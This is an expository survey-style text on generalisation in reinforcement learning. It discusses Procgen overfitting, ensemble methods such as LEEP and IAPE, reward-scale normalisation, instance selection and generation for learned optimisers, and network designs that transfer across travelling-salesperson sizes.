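Keshari's experiments offer some support for the idea that policies fail by repeating themselves. A trained PPO policy assigns a probability to each action. The agent can sample from these probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable action. In Miner, another Procgen game, agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 5.93 on new levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they took the most probable one. Random play averaged 1.17.

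Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may get stuck repeating a failing sequence of moves, but does not isolate this cause. Merging those of the 15 actions that have the same effect did not improve the scores, which is evidence against another possible cause, that duplicate actions split the probability of a good move. The gaps Keshari reports also imply that always taking the most probable action scored only about 1.2 on the training levels, against about 7.5 for sampling actions from the policy, so unfamiliar levels cannot be the whole reason for the poor result. In a third game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored higher on new levels than sampling did, 25.79 against 22.89.

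### Training several policies to agree

Ghosh and colleagues turned their theory into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies at once, each on a random sample of the training levels drawn with replacement, so a level can appear several times in one sample and be missing from another. Where the four policies disagree, the training levels do not determine the best action. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which is used on the new levels.

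For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An action can therefore remain likely even if only one policy favours it. For example, if three policies go left with 95% probability and the fourth goes right with 95% probability, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A plain average would go right only 27.5% of the time.

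On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. The paper shows the gains as learning curves and gives no overall figure. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than the score of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and a version of LEEP that used the plain average also did worse than the full method. Both the penalty and the way of combining the policies therefore seem to matter.

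Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of policies is a crude approximation of everything the agent might believe. The theory also starts from the agent's uncertainty. It implies that more training levels should help, but not whether 500 or 10,000 will be enough. The main strategy it supports, trying something else after a mistake, is of little use in games like CoinRun, where touching an obstacle ends the episode and the agent can only be more careful beforehand.

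### Shortcuts that work only on training levels

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the training levels. They define an instance as fully repeatable, meaning that the same sequence of actions always has the same result. An agent that has played a level thousands of times can know what lies beyond the edge of the screen, which it often cannot know in the game as a whole.

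They illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has several levers. Suppose there are ten, of which one pays out 60% of the time and the others 30%. The best general policy is always to pull the good lever. But now suppose that the agent practises on a single recorded instance, in which the result of every pull is fixed in advance. At any given pull, the chance that at least one lever pays is

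$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.98.$$

An agent that memorises which levers pay at which moment therefore wins about 98% of the time in training. The pattern it has learned exists in that recording but not in the machine, so it doesn't help on a new recording. If the agent picked at random among the paying levers in training, its memorised choices win only about 36% of the time on the new recording. Always pulling the good lever would win 60% on average in both cases.

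A finite training set breaks the Markov assumption. In the true game, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state. In a small set of fixed levels, they also depend on the agent's history, which can reveal which level it is in. The agent may recognise the level by its background, or because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. Averaging over all possible training sets recovers the true probabilities, and a large enough set comes close to them.

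Bertran and colleagues compare the resulting behaviour to speed-running, in which a human player uses perfect memory of a game to finish it as fast as possible. Suppose half of all levels have a saw hidden just beyond a ledge. An agent that stops to look always survives and reaches the coin after 70 steps. An agent that jumps blindly reaches it after 50 steps if there is no saw and dies if there is one. If the coin gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.49 after 70.

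| Policy | Average return, training levels | Average return, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always look first | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Jump blindly where the level seems familiar and safe | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The second row shows the results if the agent recognises every training level correctly but treats half of the new ones as safe, whether or not they have a saw. It would solve all the training levels but only 75% of the new ones. Training would still favour this policy because it earns more on the training levels, which are the ones that count towards its score.

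In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran and colleagues prove that the best policy for a finite training set scores at least as well on that set as the best general policy, and no better on the full distribution, though the two need not differ. One reviewer, in a review published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020), points out that the proof shows only that training is prone to shortcuts specific to the training instances. Experiments are needed to show whether agents take them.

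### A bound on the gap

They also derive a limit on how far training performance can exceed performance on new instances. Let n be the number of training instances, I the training set and π the resulting policy. Write V^I for the policy's average return on the training set and V for its average over the whole distribution. If all returns lie between −C/2 and C/2, then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{I}_{\pi} - V_{\pi}\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n}\,\mathrm{MI}(I;\pi)}.$$

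The average on the left is over random draws of the training set. MI stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much the finished policy reveals about the levels it trained on. It is zero if training would have produced the same policy on any set of levels.

Bertran and colleagues put the absolute value inside the average, but the inequality cannot hold in that form. If someone picks a policy without looking at the levels, the mutual information is zero, and so is the right-hand side. The policy's score on any particular 500 levels will still differ slightly from its overall average by chance. These differences cancel only if we average them before taking the absolute value.

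Quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound if the mutual information stays the same. But if the policy memorises a constant amount about every level, the mutual information grows in proportion to the number of levels and the bound doesn't shrink. The bound therefore depends on the amount of information per level. In the paper's experiments a coin is worth 10, so returns lie between 0 and 10 and C is 20. Once the policy holds more than about 0.18 bits per level, or 90 bits for 500 levels, the bound exceeds 10, the largest difference possible, and no longer rules anything out. Networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters can easily store that much. The formula is more useful as a reason to limit what a policy memorises than as a way to predict its score.

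### Keeping shortcuts out of training

One remedy, IAPE, divides the training levels into ten groups. A shared network processes the images and the history, and each group has its own small policy on top. The agent acts according to the average of the ten policies, both in training and on new levels. A shortcut that only one group's policy learns therefore has little influence on the agent's actions. IAPE also penalises large weights in the network.

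IAPE was tested on CoinRun with 500 training levels and 256 million steps. One comparison method covers random patches of the image so that the agent relies less on details such as the background.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| Weight penalty and covered patches | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| IAPE | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

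IAPE closed about half of the gap between the baseline and an agent with unlimited levels. It scored only 0.24 higher than covered patches, and each score has an uncertainty of about 0.2, so much simpler methods may do nearly as well. When each group's policy collected its own experience, results on new levels were worse, which supports the idea that playing by consensus suppresses shortcuts.

The agents' speed is a more direct test of the theory. When they reached the coin on training levels, agents trained on unlimited levels took an average of 4.7 steps longer than the baseline, and IAPE agents took 2.7 steps longer, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. The baseline was somewhat faster, as the theory predicts, but the differences varied widely between levels and shrank to 1.5 and 1.1 steps on new levels. The study used only one game, CoinRun, which one of the conference's reviewers raised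 as a weakness.

### What remains unexplained

In practice, LEEP and IAPE both train several policies on different parts of the training set and push them to agree. We therefore can't tell from their success which theory is closer to the truth. Policies trained this way may do better because they allow for uncertainty, because they avoid shortcuts, or both.

The theories differ more clearly on memory. Ghosh and colleagues see memory as a way for an agent to notice that its first attempt failed and try something else. Bertran and colleagues agree that an agent may need its history to infer what it cannot see, but warn that this history can also help it recognise a training level. Cobbe and colleagues gave their maze agents memory because the agents could not explore well without it. These agents overfitted more than the ones in CoinRun, but the games were different, so memory may not have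 been the reason.

Neither theory explains why training scores can rise with more levels. Both concern which policy is best given the training set, and barely address how hard that policy is to find. Bertran and colleagues' reasoning implies that a small set should allow the highest training scores, since it is the easiest to exploit. But the agents in CoinRun-Platforms scored higher in training with unlimited levels than with 100, so they cannot have found the best policy for the 100 levels.

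Network design also affects generalisation in a way that neither theory predicts. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) changed one step in IMPALA-CNN. The standard version passes on where each visual feature appears in the image, while theirs averages each feature over the whole image. Across the 16 Procgen games, their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest standard one, with 35% fewer parameters. In a comparison on the easy setting, the two designs did almost equally well on the training levels and differed mainly on new ones.

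Both designs used the same training levels and algorithm, so the number of levels and their reuse cannot account for the difference on their own. The new design may memorise less about each level, or it may start with better assumptions about how games work. Either explanation would fit one of the theories, but only after the fact. Trumpp and colleagues found the improvement by accident, when a programming mistake removed most of one layer and the agent still played well.

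## How reward scales and instance mixes affect training

In CoinRun, the coin is worth the same on every level, so a success on one level counts about as much in training as a success on another. In function minimisation, values can differ widely between functions. In *READY*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a learned optimiser on 16 standard functions. The lowest value the optimiser found averaged about 3.4 on one function and about 32 million on another. If rewards differ this much in scale, a few instances can determine most of what the policy learns.

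### One instance a thousand times larger

Suppose a policy trains on two equally frequent instances. On each one, it chooses a large or small step, receives a reward and stops.

| Instance | Reward for large step | Reward for small step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 800 | 1,200 |

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, make an action more or less likely according to its *advantage*, the amount by which its return exceeds what the agent expected. In the basic version, the policy's parameters θ change by

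$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where A is the advantage of action a in state s. If the policy starts by choosing either step with equal probability, it expects 1 on the first instance and 1,000 on the second. The advantages are therefore ±0.2 and ±200, and an action on the second instance changes the policy 1,000 times as much.

If the policy can't tell the instances apart, the second instance dominates training and the policy learns to take the small step, which is wrong for the first. If it can tell them apart, it can learn both, but it learns the first much more slowly. With simple gradient steps and separate parameters for each instance, a policy that takes 50 updates to give the right action 90% probability on the second instance takes about 50,000 on the first. Real networks share most of their parameters between instances, so both effects can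 occur.

The algorithm is still maximising its objective, the average raw return. The small step earns 600.4 on average over the two instances and the large step earns 400.6, so the small step is the better single choice by this measure. The bias comes from averaging returns that have different scales.

Large rewards cause a further problem for algorithms that predict returns. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show that doubling the size of the predicted quantity quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers, because those updates depend on the product of the prediction errors and the top layer's weights, which both grow with that quantity. A step size that works for returns near 1 can therefore be far too large for returns near 1,000, even if the agent trains on only one instance.

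### Why normalising the whole batch does not help

Many programs already normalise advantages by subtracting the mean advantage in each small batch of experience and dividing by the standard deviation, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes. Standard implementations of PPO do this, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025).

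In the example, a batch with each action taken once on each instance contains the advantages −0.2, 0.2, −200 and 200. Their standard deviation is about 141.

| Advantages | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | ±0.2 | ±200 |
| Normalised over the batch | ±0.0014 | ±1.41 |
| Normalised per instance | ±1 | ±1 |

Normalising over the batch gives the update a convenient overall size, but it divides every number by the same 141, so the ratio between the instances remains 1,000.

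Normalising the raw returns in the same way creates another problem. The four returns have a mean of 500.5 and a standard deviation of 519, so the two actions on the first instance score −0.9626 and −0.9618. Both scores are negative because returns on this instance are low whatever the agent does. Each update on it makes the action the agent has just tried less likely, and noise can easily hide the small difference between the two actions.

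### Clipping and compressing rewards

One early remedy, used by DQN to learn Atari games, was to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This allowed one step size to work across many games, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that clipping changes the agent's goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. When most non-zero rewards are larger than 1, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

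In the example with two instances, clipping turns 800 and 1,200 into 1, so the second instance no longer provides information about which step is better. Clipping causes the same problem in the travelling salesperson problem if the reward is the negative length of the finished tour, because the tours of length 4 and 4.83 around the square would both earn −1.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a milder alternative, in which the agent learns compressed values. A square root, for example, turns 1 and 1,000 into 1 and about 32. This keeps their order and shrinks the ratio between them, but the instance with larger values still has more influence on training. In Atari, this kind of compression worked better than Pop-Art, the adaptive normalisation that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed.

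Even with clipped rewards, returns can differ in scale across games because some games give rewards more often. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the scale also changes as the agent improves, so designers can't correct for it in advance.

### Normalising each instance or problem type

Hessel and colleagues adapted Pop-Art to an agent that learns 57 Atari games with one network. For each game i, the program keeps a moving average μᵢ of the returns and an estimate σᵢ of their standard deviation. It then uses the normalised return

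$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

in the updates. When μᵢ and σᵢ change, the program also adjusts the last layer of the value network, so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The table shows the median score over the games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%.

| | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 59.7% | 0.3% |
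| Normalised per game | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, the agent without normalisation learned almost nothing on the typical game. This is strong evidence that reward scale matters in training, but not that normalisation helps on new instances, because the agent was trained and tested on the same games. The method could be tested on new games, because the policy never receives the game's identity and the program needs the averages only during training.

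Researchers now use similar methods to train language models, where each prompt is an instance. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method from the earlier system AgentRL that normalises advantages separately for each task:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{A_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}.$$

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages for task i in the current batch, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. This normalisation equalises the size of the updates across tasks but does not correct for other differences, such as how much the model still explores on each task.

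Language models often produce several answers to each prompt, and a common method divides the differences in reward by the spread of rewards for that prompt. Answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 then count as far apart as answers that score 0 and 1. *OneThinker* (2025), a model for questions about images and videos, avoids this by dividing by a moving average of the spread for the whole task. Without any such division, tasks with sparse rewards, such as mathematics, dominate those with small ranges of reward, such as locating an object in an image.

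The spread of scores for a whole task also has to exclude differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose the answers to a hard prompt score 0.1 and 0.3, and those to an easy one score 0.7 and 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.1 within each prompt but 0.32 over all four answers. Dividing by 0.32 instead of 0.1 would make this task's updates about three times smaller only because its prompts vary in difficulty. *GoLongRL* (2026), a method for training models on long texts, therefore squares the standard deviation within each prompt, averages the squares and takes the square root.

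*MedGRPO* (2025), which trains models on medical videos, converts each score to a reward using an S-shaped curve fitted to each combination of dataset and task. A median result therefore earns the same reward for every dataset and task, even though the median score for one kind of task is about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. But the curve flattens at both ends, so improving an already excellent answer adds little reward.

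All of these methods discard information about the size of rewards, which is a mistake when size reflects importance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* preserves the ratios between several reward terms within one robot task, because normalising each term separately would remove their relative scale. A delivery company may likewise want its longest routes to count most. Normalisation gives every instance or type similar weight, which is also a choice of objective.

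### Rewarding relative improvement

For function minimisation, a reward can measure what share of the possible improvement the search has achieved. Huang and colleagues score a run by the part that remains,

$$F=\frac{y_{\text{end}}-y^*}{y_{\text{start}}-y^*},$$

where y* is the function's minimum and the other two values are the objective at the end and start of the run. They take the median over repeated runs on each function and then average over functions. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means no progress. If each step earns its reduction in the best value divided by the same denominator, the undiscounted return is 1 − F.

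This removes differences in units, but it requires a known or estimated minimum. It also makes the reward depend on the starting point. If a search starts at 1,000,000 and the minimum is 0, getting down to 100 earns 0.9999. Continuing from 100 to 1 earns only about 0.0001, although the same improvement would earn 0.99 in a run that started at 100. The policy therefore gets very little reward for refining its solutions on functions where the search starts at a very high value. Rewarding every tenfold reduction equally would fix this, but might encourage unnecessary precision.

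Huang and colleagues used the score to guide a search in which a language model writes reward functions for three optimisers trained by reinforcement learning. The new rewards gave better average results than hand-designed ones in 36 of 48 comparisons (16 functions per optimiser). Some of the improvements were tiny. On one function, the average objective value fell from 31.1 to 30.9 (lower is better), while individual runs varied by about 7. The search also appears to have scored candidate rewards on the same test functions used in the final comparison, which may therefore favour the new rewards. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reward scale.

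### Running averages in vehicle routing

*ROUTEFINDER* (2024) tests normalisation on delivery problems, in which vehicles leave a depot and must serve every customer at the lowest total cost. One policy learns 16 variants of the problem by reinforcement learning, with the negative cost as its reward. The variants differ in their optional rules, such as delivery time windows or a limit on route length. For 100 customers, the average cost of the best known solutions ranges from 9.7 to 29.5 across the variants.

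The program tracks the average reward of each variant k. If r̄ is the average in the current batch, t the training step and r̂ the running average, the simple version is

$$\hat r_t^{(k)}=\frac{(t-1)\hat r_{t-1}^{(k)}+\bar r_t^{(k)}}{t},$$

and the smoothed version is

$$\hat r_t^{(k)}=(1-\alpha)\hat r_{t-1}^{(k)}+\alpha\bar r_t^{(k)}.$$

Both running averages start from the average of the first batch. In the exponential average, the smoothing factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results fade. With α = 0.25, a running average of −20 followed by a batch average of −16 becomes −19. At step 100, the simple average would move only from −20 to −19.96, so it lags far behind an improving policy.

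The program can then subtract the running average from each reward or divide the reward by the average's absolute value. Dividing by the smoothed average with α = 0.25 worked best in the experiments, which *ROUTEFINDER* reports as plots.

Subtraction should make no difference at all. The training method compares each solution with the average of N solutions to the same instance, so any constant c that the program subtracts from all of them cancels:

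$$(r_i-c)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j-c)=r_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j.$$

Dividing by each variant's average cost changes the update. On variants with average costs of 10 and 30, a solution whose cost is 1% below average has a raw advantage of 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. After division, both advantages are 0.01.

The benefit of normalisation is probably modest. *ROUTEFINDER* combined an older system's encoder, the part of the network that processes the problem, with its own training methods. With 100 customers, this narrowed the cost gap to the best known solutions on all 16 variants, by 0.15 to 0.56 percentage points. On the basic variant, the gap fell from 1.99% to 1.83%. Normalisation was only one of the changes, so it accounts for at most part of this gain.

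Dividing by the average suits routing because costs are positive and their differences tend to grow with their size. It suits function minimisation less well, because adding a million to every value of a function leaves the problem unchanged but makes the normalised differences tiny. They become huge if the average reward is close to zero. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the standard deviation, which Pop-Art uses.

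### How often each instance appears

An instance's influence on training depends on both how often it appears and the scale of its rewards. In the example with two instances, the first would have to appear 1,000 times as often as the second to have equal influence.

Earlier routing systems filled each batch with a single variant, so every update favoured one kind of problem. *ROUTEFINDER* mixes variants within each batch, which made training more stable. In one experiment, the share of instances with time windows fell from 50% to 25% and then 10%. Mixing helped most on the variants that had become rare.

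Some programs choose training instances by how much the model seems likely to learn from them. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) proposes such a scheduler for language models and recommends rescaling the learning signal to between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, the scheduler may favour prompts with large signal values even if they teach the model little. Reward scale could then bias both the choice of instances and the updates.

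### Retraining on a representative subset

Benjamins, Cenikj and colleagues (2024), in *Instance Selection for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether over-represented training instances limit transfer. They trained a PPO agent on the full training set, then ran it on the same instances and recorded its actions and rewards. They described each instance by these records, either raw or as 24 summary features, such as the mean and measures of how the values fluctuate over time. In some versions, they added a description of the instance itself.

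A program called SELECTOR then links instances whose descriptions are sufficiently similar and picks a subset by one of two rules. The first rule requires every instance to be in the subset or linked to a member of it. The second forbids links between members, and the program adds instances until any further addition would break the rule. Finally, Benjamins and colleagues train the agent again on the subset, for as many steps as before.

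Suppose 90 of 100 training instances are nearly identical and the other ten are all different. If SELECTOR keeps one of the 90 and all ten of the others, the common kind falls from 90% of the training set to about 9%. This helps if the kind was common only because of how the set was assembled. But if 90% of future instances are also of that kind, the subset represents them worse than the original set.

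The experiments covered two tasks, each with 10 random seeds. In the artificial Sigmoid task, the agent approximates two S-shaped curves. At each step, it chooses from 5 values for one curve and 10 for the other. Instances differ in the slope and position of the curves. There were 300 training and 300 test instances, and each agent trained for 10,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes.

In the second task, the agent set the step size of CMA-ES on ten functions of ten variables. The training set had four instances of each function and the test set had one. Agents trained for a million steps with the reward that Shala and colleagues used. The agents also observed the numbers identifying the function and instance.

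On both tasks, agents trained on selected subsets did better on the test instances than agents trained on the full set. On CMA-ES, SELECTOR often kept only one of the four instances of Step Ellipsoidal and one of the four for each of two forms of Rosenbrock. The best settings differed between the tasks, but features based on rewards, or on rewards and actions together, worked well on both.

Benjamins and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each test instance and tested it on that instance. They expected these single-instance agents to set an upper limit on performance, since each could specialise completely. On CMA-ES, however, the agents trained on selected subsets of instances beat them. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that single-instance agents get stuck in poor local solutions, which are policies that no small change would improve, and that varied experience helps training escape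 them. They point out that Shala and colleagues' policy also had a good starting point, because it first imitated CSA.

This explanation is plausible but untested. It is consistent with CoinRun-Platforms, where agents scored higher in training when the number of levels was unlimited. The score of an agent trained on a single instance is an upper limit only if training finds the best policy for that instance. Reward scale may also have contributed, since very large returns can disrupt learning even on one function.

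*ROUTEFINDER* includes a similar comparison, but it provides weaker evidence that variety helps. On the variant that limits route length, a specialist policy averaged a cost of 16.00, and the policy trained on all variants averaged 15.96. The general policy also had a newer encoder, though. With the specialist's encoder, it averaged 16.04, slightly worse than the specialist.

### How far the selection result reaches

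The CMA-ES test used new instances of the ten training functions, so it shows an easier kind of transfer than the transfer to new functions that Adriaensen and colleagues tested. Their training method keeps a separate controller for each training instance, which may have limited the effect of unequal reward scales.

Selection also requires training twice. The second agent trains for as many steps as the agent it is compared with, but the whole procedure uses about twice as many. A fairer comparison would also give the extra steps to the agent trained on the full set. In the Sigmoid task, the full-set agent played each instance only about three times. An agent trained on a subset of 30 instances would play each one about 33 times, so extra practice may explain part of the gain.

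Benjamins and colleagues included five random subsets, each with 10% of the training instances, which could separate the effect of using fewer instances from the effect of choosing them well. In discussing the results, however, they compare the selected subsets only with the full set and the single-instance agents. They also tried many versions of SELECTOR and highlighted those with the best test scores, which tends to overstate the benefit, as with the choice of checkpoints described earlier.

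They acknowledge that the rewards in CMA-ES have different scales, which may hinder learning, and leave normalising them per instance to future work. Removing instances of a function with large rewards makes both that function and its large updates rarer in training. The subset may therefore have helped by covering the instances more evenly, by reducing the dominance of large rewards, or both. Repeating the experiment with normalised rewards would help separate these effects.

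### Generating more varied instances

In *Instance Generation for Meta-Black-Box Optimization through Latent Space Reverse Engineering*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) generate new functions instead of selecting from existing instances. They start with 24 standard functions, vary the number of dimensions, and shift and rotate them to produce 32,400 instances. They measure features of each instance, such as its convexity, and train a neural network to compress them into two numbers.

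These two numbers are each function's coordinates on a map. Wang and colleagues laid a 16 by 16 grid over the map and searched for a formula whose features matched each grid point, which gave 256 new functions. To test this set, they trained four learned optimisers, at least three of which use reinforcement learning, on it and three other sets. They then scored the optimisers on functions held back from all four sets, with higher scores being better.

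| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| New functions from the grid | 0.798 |
| Shifted and rotated standard functions | 0.794 |
| Mixtures of standard functions | 0.784 |
| Functions from an earlier generator | 0.782 |

The new set leads the standard functions by only 0.004, while the reported standard deviations are around 0.05. Wang and colleagues used the same random seed for every training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order would hold with other seeds. The new functions have 2, 5 or 10 dimensions, while the standard functions and their mixtures all have 10, so this variety may explain some of the difference.

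Wang and colleagues also tested the optimisers on tuning machine-learning models, planning drone flights and fitting proteins together. The new training set did best overall, but they plot the average of one divided by each set's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5, whether the margin is large or as small as 0.004. The results are encouraging for training on varied instances, but they do not show how much a user would gain.

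## How representation affects transfer and comparison

Wang and colleagues generated functions with 2, 5 or 10 variables. An optimiser that trains on all of them can't simply take the list of variables as its input, because the list's length varies between functions. The *representation*, the encoding of an instance and its current state as input to the policy, therefore limits which instances the policy can handle.

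To work on a new instance, the policy's input representation has to fit the instance's size, keep values in the range seen during training, and carry information that still has meaning for that instance. If the size doesn't fit, the program usually stops with an error. The other two failures are harder to notice because the policy still produces an action.

### Why identifiers fail

Suppose a policy trains on 40 functions and its input includes the function's number. A common encoding uses 40 inputs, with the current function's input set to 1 and the rest to 0. The policy can then learn that function 7 needs large steps and function 8 small ones, but the encoding has no input for a 41st function.

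If a policy identifies each function by a separate input set to 0 or 1, reserving spare inputs for new functions doesn't help it generalise. Gradient-based training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A spare input is 0 in every training episode, so its weights keep their random starting values. Setting it to 1 for function 41, which wasn't in training, then adds arbitrary numbers to the policy's calculation. Entering the identifier as a single number doesn't help either, because function 41 need not resemble function 40.

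Benjamins and colleagues gave their CMA-ES agents a number identifying each function. The agents could interpret these numbers at test time only because the test reused the ten training functions. They could not have interpreted the number of an eleventh function, because they would not have seen it in training.

A measured property is more useful because a policy trained at gravities of 5 and 9 has some basis for acting at 7. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) similarly point out that networks with a separate module for each training context offer no clear way to handle a new one. They instead use a shared network that computes the module's weights from a description of the context, so a new description produces a new module.

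### Networks that accept any number of cities

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so one that takes the coordinates of 50 cities as 100 numbers cannot take 60 cities. A designer could leave room for 200 cities and fill the unused places with zeros, but if the network trained only on 50-city instances, the weights for places 51 to 200 would stay untrained. The network also has different weights for each position in the list, so its answer can depend on the order of the cities, and 50 cities can be listed in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders.

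A graph network avoids both problems by applying the same weights to every city. It starts with a vector, or list of numbers, for each city, computed from the city's coordinates. Each layer then updates the vector hᵢ of city i using its neighbours N(i):

$$h_i' = h_i + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathrm{Norm}\big(U h_i + \underset{j \in N(i)}{\mathrm{Aggr}}\; g_{ij} \odot V h_j\big)\Big).$$

U and V are matrices of learned weights, and g_ij holds numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each feature passes from city j to city i. Aggr takes the sum, mean or maximum of the neighbours' contributions. Norm rescales the result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, another part of the network scores the possible next cities. No weight is tied to a particular city, so the network has the same number of weights for 20 cities as for 200.

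Attention networks, such as the one Kool and colleagues used, share this property. The network updates each city's vector with a weighted average of all the others, where the weights depend on how well each pair of vectors matches. In function minimisation, a designer can apply one small network to every variable, or use a fixed number of inputs however many variables there are. Shala and colleagues did the latter, giving their policy the step size and a summary of the search so far.

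A policy that can accept a larger instance may still solve it poorly. Attention weights add up to 1, so they spread more thinly as cities are added. Suppose the most important city has a matching score 3 points above all the others, which gives it e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of any other city. It receives 29% of the total weight among 50 cities, but only 9% among 200. The next layer then receives a blend unlike any in its training. A larger tour also requires more decisions, which creates more chances for mistakes.

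### From 50 cities to 200

In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020), Joshi, Cappart and colleagues tested which design choices help networks solve instances larger than those in training. Most of the networks trained on random instances with 20 to 50 cities. The test set had 1,280 instances of each size from 10 to 200 cities, in steps of ten, and the measure was the percentage by which a tour exceeded the optimal length. The networks learned by imitating optimal tours rather than by reinforcement learning, except in experiments that compared learning methods.

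They plot the results as curves. The table gives the direction of each effect on instances larger than those in training.

| Choice | Better on larger instances | Worse on larger instances |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of each city | The nearest 20% of cities | A fixed number of cities, or all of them |
| Combining neighbours | Mean or maximum | Sum |
| Normalisation | Statistics of the current data | Statistics stored from training |
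| Building the tour | One city at a time | All links predicted at once |
| Learning, most probable city each time | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| Learning, with a wider search | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |

The choice of neighbours affects how far information can travel across the map. The standard network has three layers, so information travels along at most three links. If each city is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, a typical city's links reach about a quarter of the square's side when there are 50 cities, but only about an eighth when there are 200. Three layers then carry information half as far. Linking each city to the nearest 20% of the others gives it about 40 neighbours in the larger problem, which restores the original reach.

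With 40 neighbours instead of ten, the sum of similar contributions is four times as large, while their mean stays the same. On large instances, networks that summed these contributions did worse than networks that ignored neighbours altogether. At the training sizes of 20 to 50 cities, the sum, mean and maximum had worked about equally well, so testing only at those sizes would not have revealed the problem.

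Normalisation can fail in the same way. Batch normalisation, a common method, usually stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature during training and uses them in testing. If a feature had mean 5 and standard deviation 1 in training, a typical value becomes 0. If its mean is 8 on larger instances, a typical value becomes 3, which later layers rarely received in training. In the experiments, using the stored statistics did worse than no normalisation. Recalculating them from the current batch of test instances helped, but it makes the result on one instance depend on the others in the batch.

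Joshi and colleagues regard their best choices as temporary fixes. Even their best network summarises an instance by averaging the vectors of its cities, and these averages were nearly identical across large instances. This is to be expected with random cities, since an average over 200 of them varies less than an average over 50. The network therefore had little information about the overall layout when it chose the next city.

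The last two rows of the table matter most for comparing algorithms. When the networks always took the most probable next city, those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation, both at the training sizes and at larger sizes. When a search kept the 128 most promising partial tours at each step, those trained by imitation did better, so a claim that one learning method transfers better is incomplete without the search setting. The networks trained by reinforcement learning gave their preferred choices very high probability, so their 128 candidates were probably much alike. The wider search is also slower, taking 372 seconds on 1,280 instances with 200 cities, against 55 seconds for always taking the most probable city.

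A network trained on instances of 20 to 50 cities did well throughout that range, but on larger instances it did no better than one trained only on 50 cities. Training directly on 200 cities was hardly practical in 2020. With reinforcement learning it took 496 hours, and the resulting network did worse on 200-city instances than one trained for 16 hours on 20 to 50 cities. This comparison is imperfect because training on 200 cities was unstable and needed a learning rate ten times lower.

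Both networks performed worse than furthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly adds the city farthest from the partial tour. Joshi and colleagues also describe a later system that handled 1,000 cities by changing the representation. It divides a large instance into many overlapping pieces of the size the network trained on, merges the network's predictions for them, and then searches for a tour.

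### One number, two scales

Beukman and colleagues show the effect of scale with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, for at most 500 steps. They compared three policies trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The first ignored the context, which here means physical quantities such as the pole's mass. The second, Concat, received the context as extra inputs alongside the state. The third, their own Decision Adapter, used the context to compute the weights of a small module inside the policy.

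In one experiment, policies were trained with a single pole mass of 0.01 and then tested on masses up to 100 times larger. (One passage gives the training mass as 0.1, but only 0.01 fits the reported inputs.) The two versions differed only in the number by which the program divided the mass before passing it to the policy.

| | Mass divided by 0.01 | Mass divided by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input in training | 1 | 0.01 |
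| Input at a test mass of 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Concat | Did not generalise at all | Much better |
| Decision Adapter | Worse than ignoring the context | Much better |

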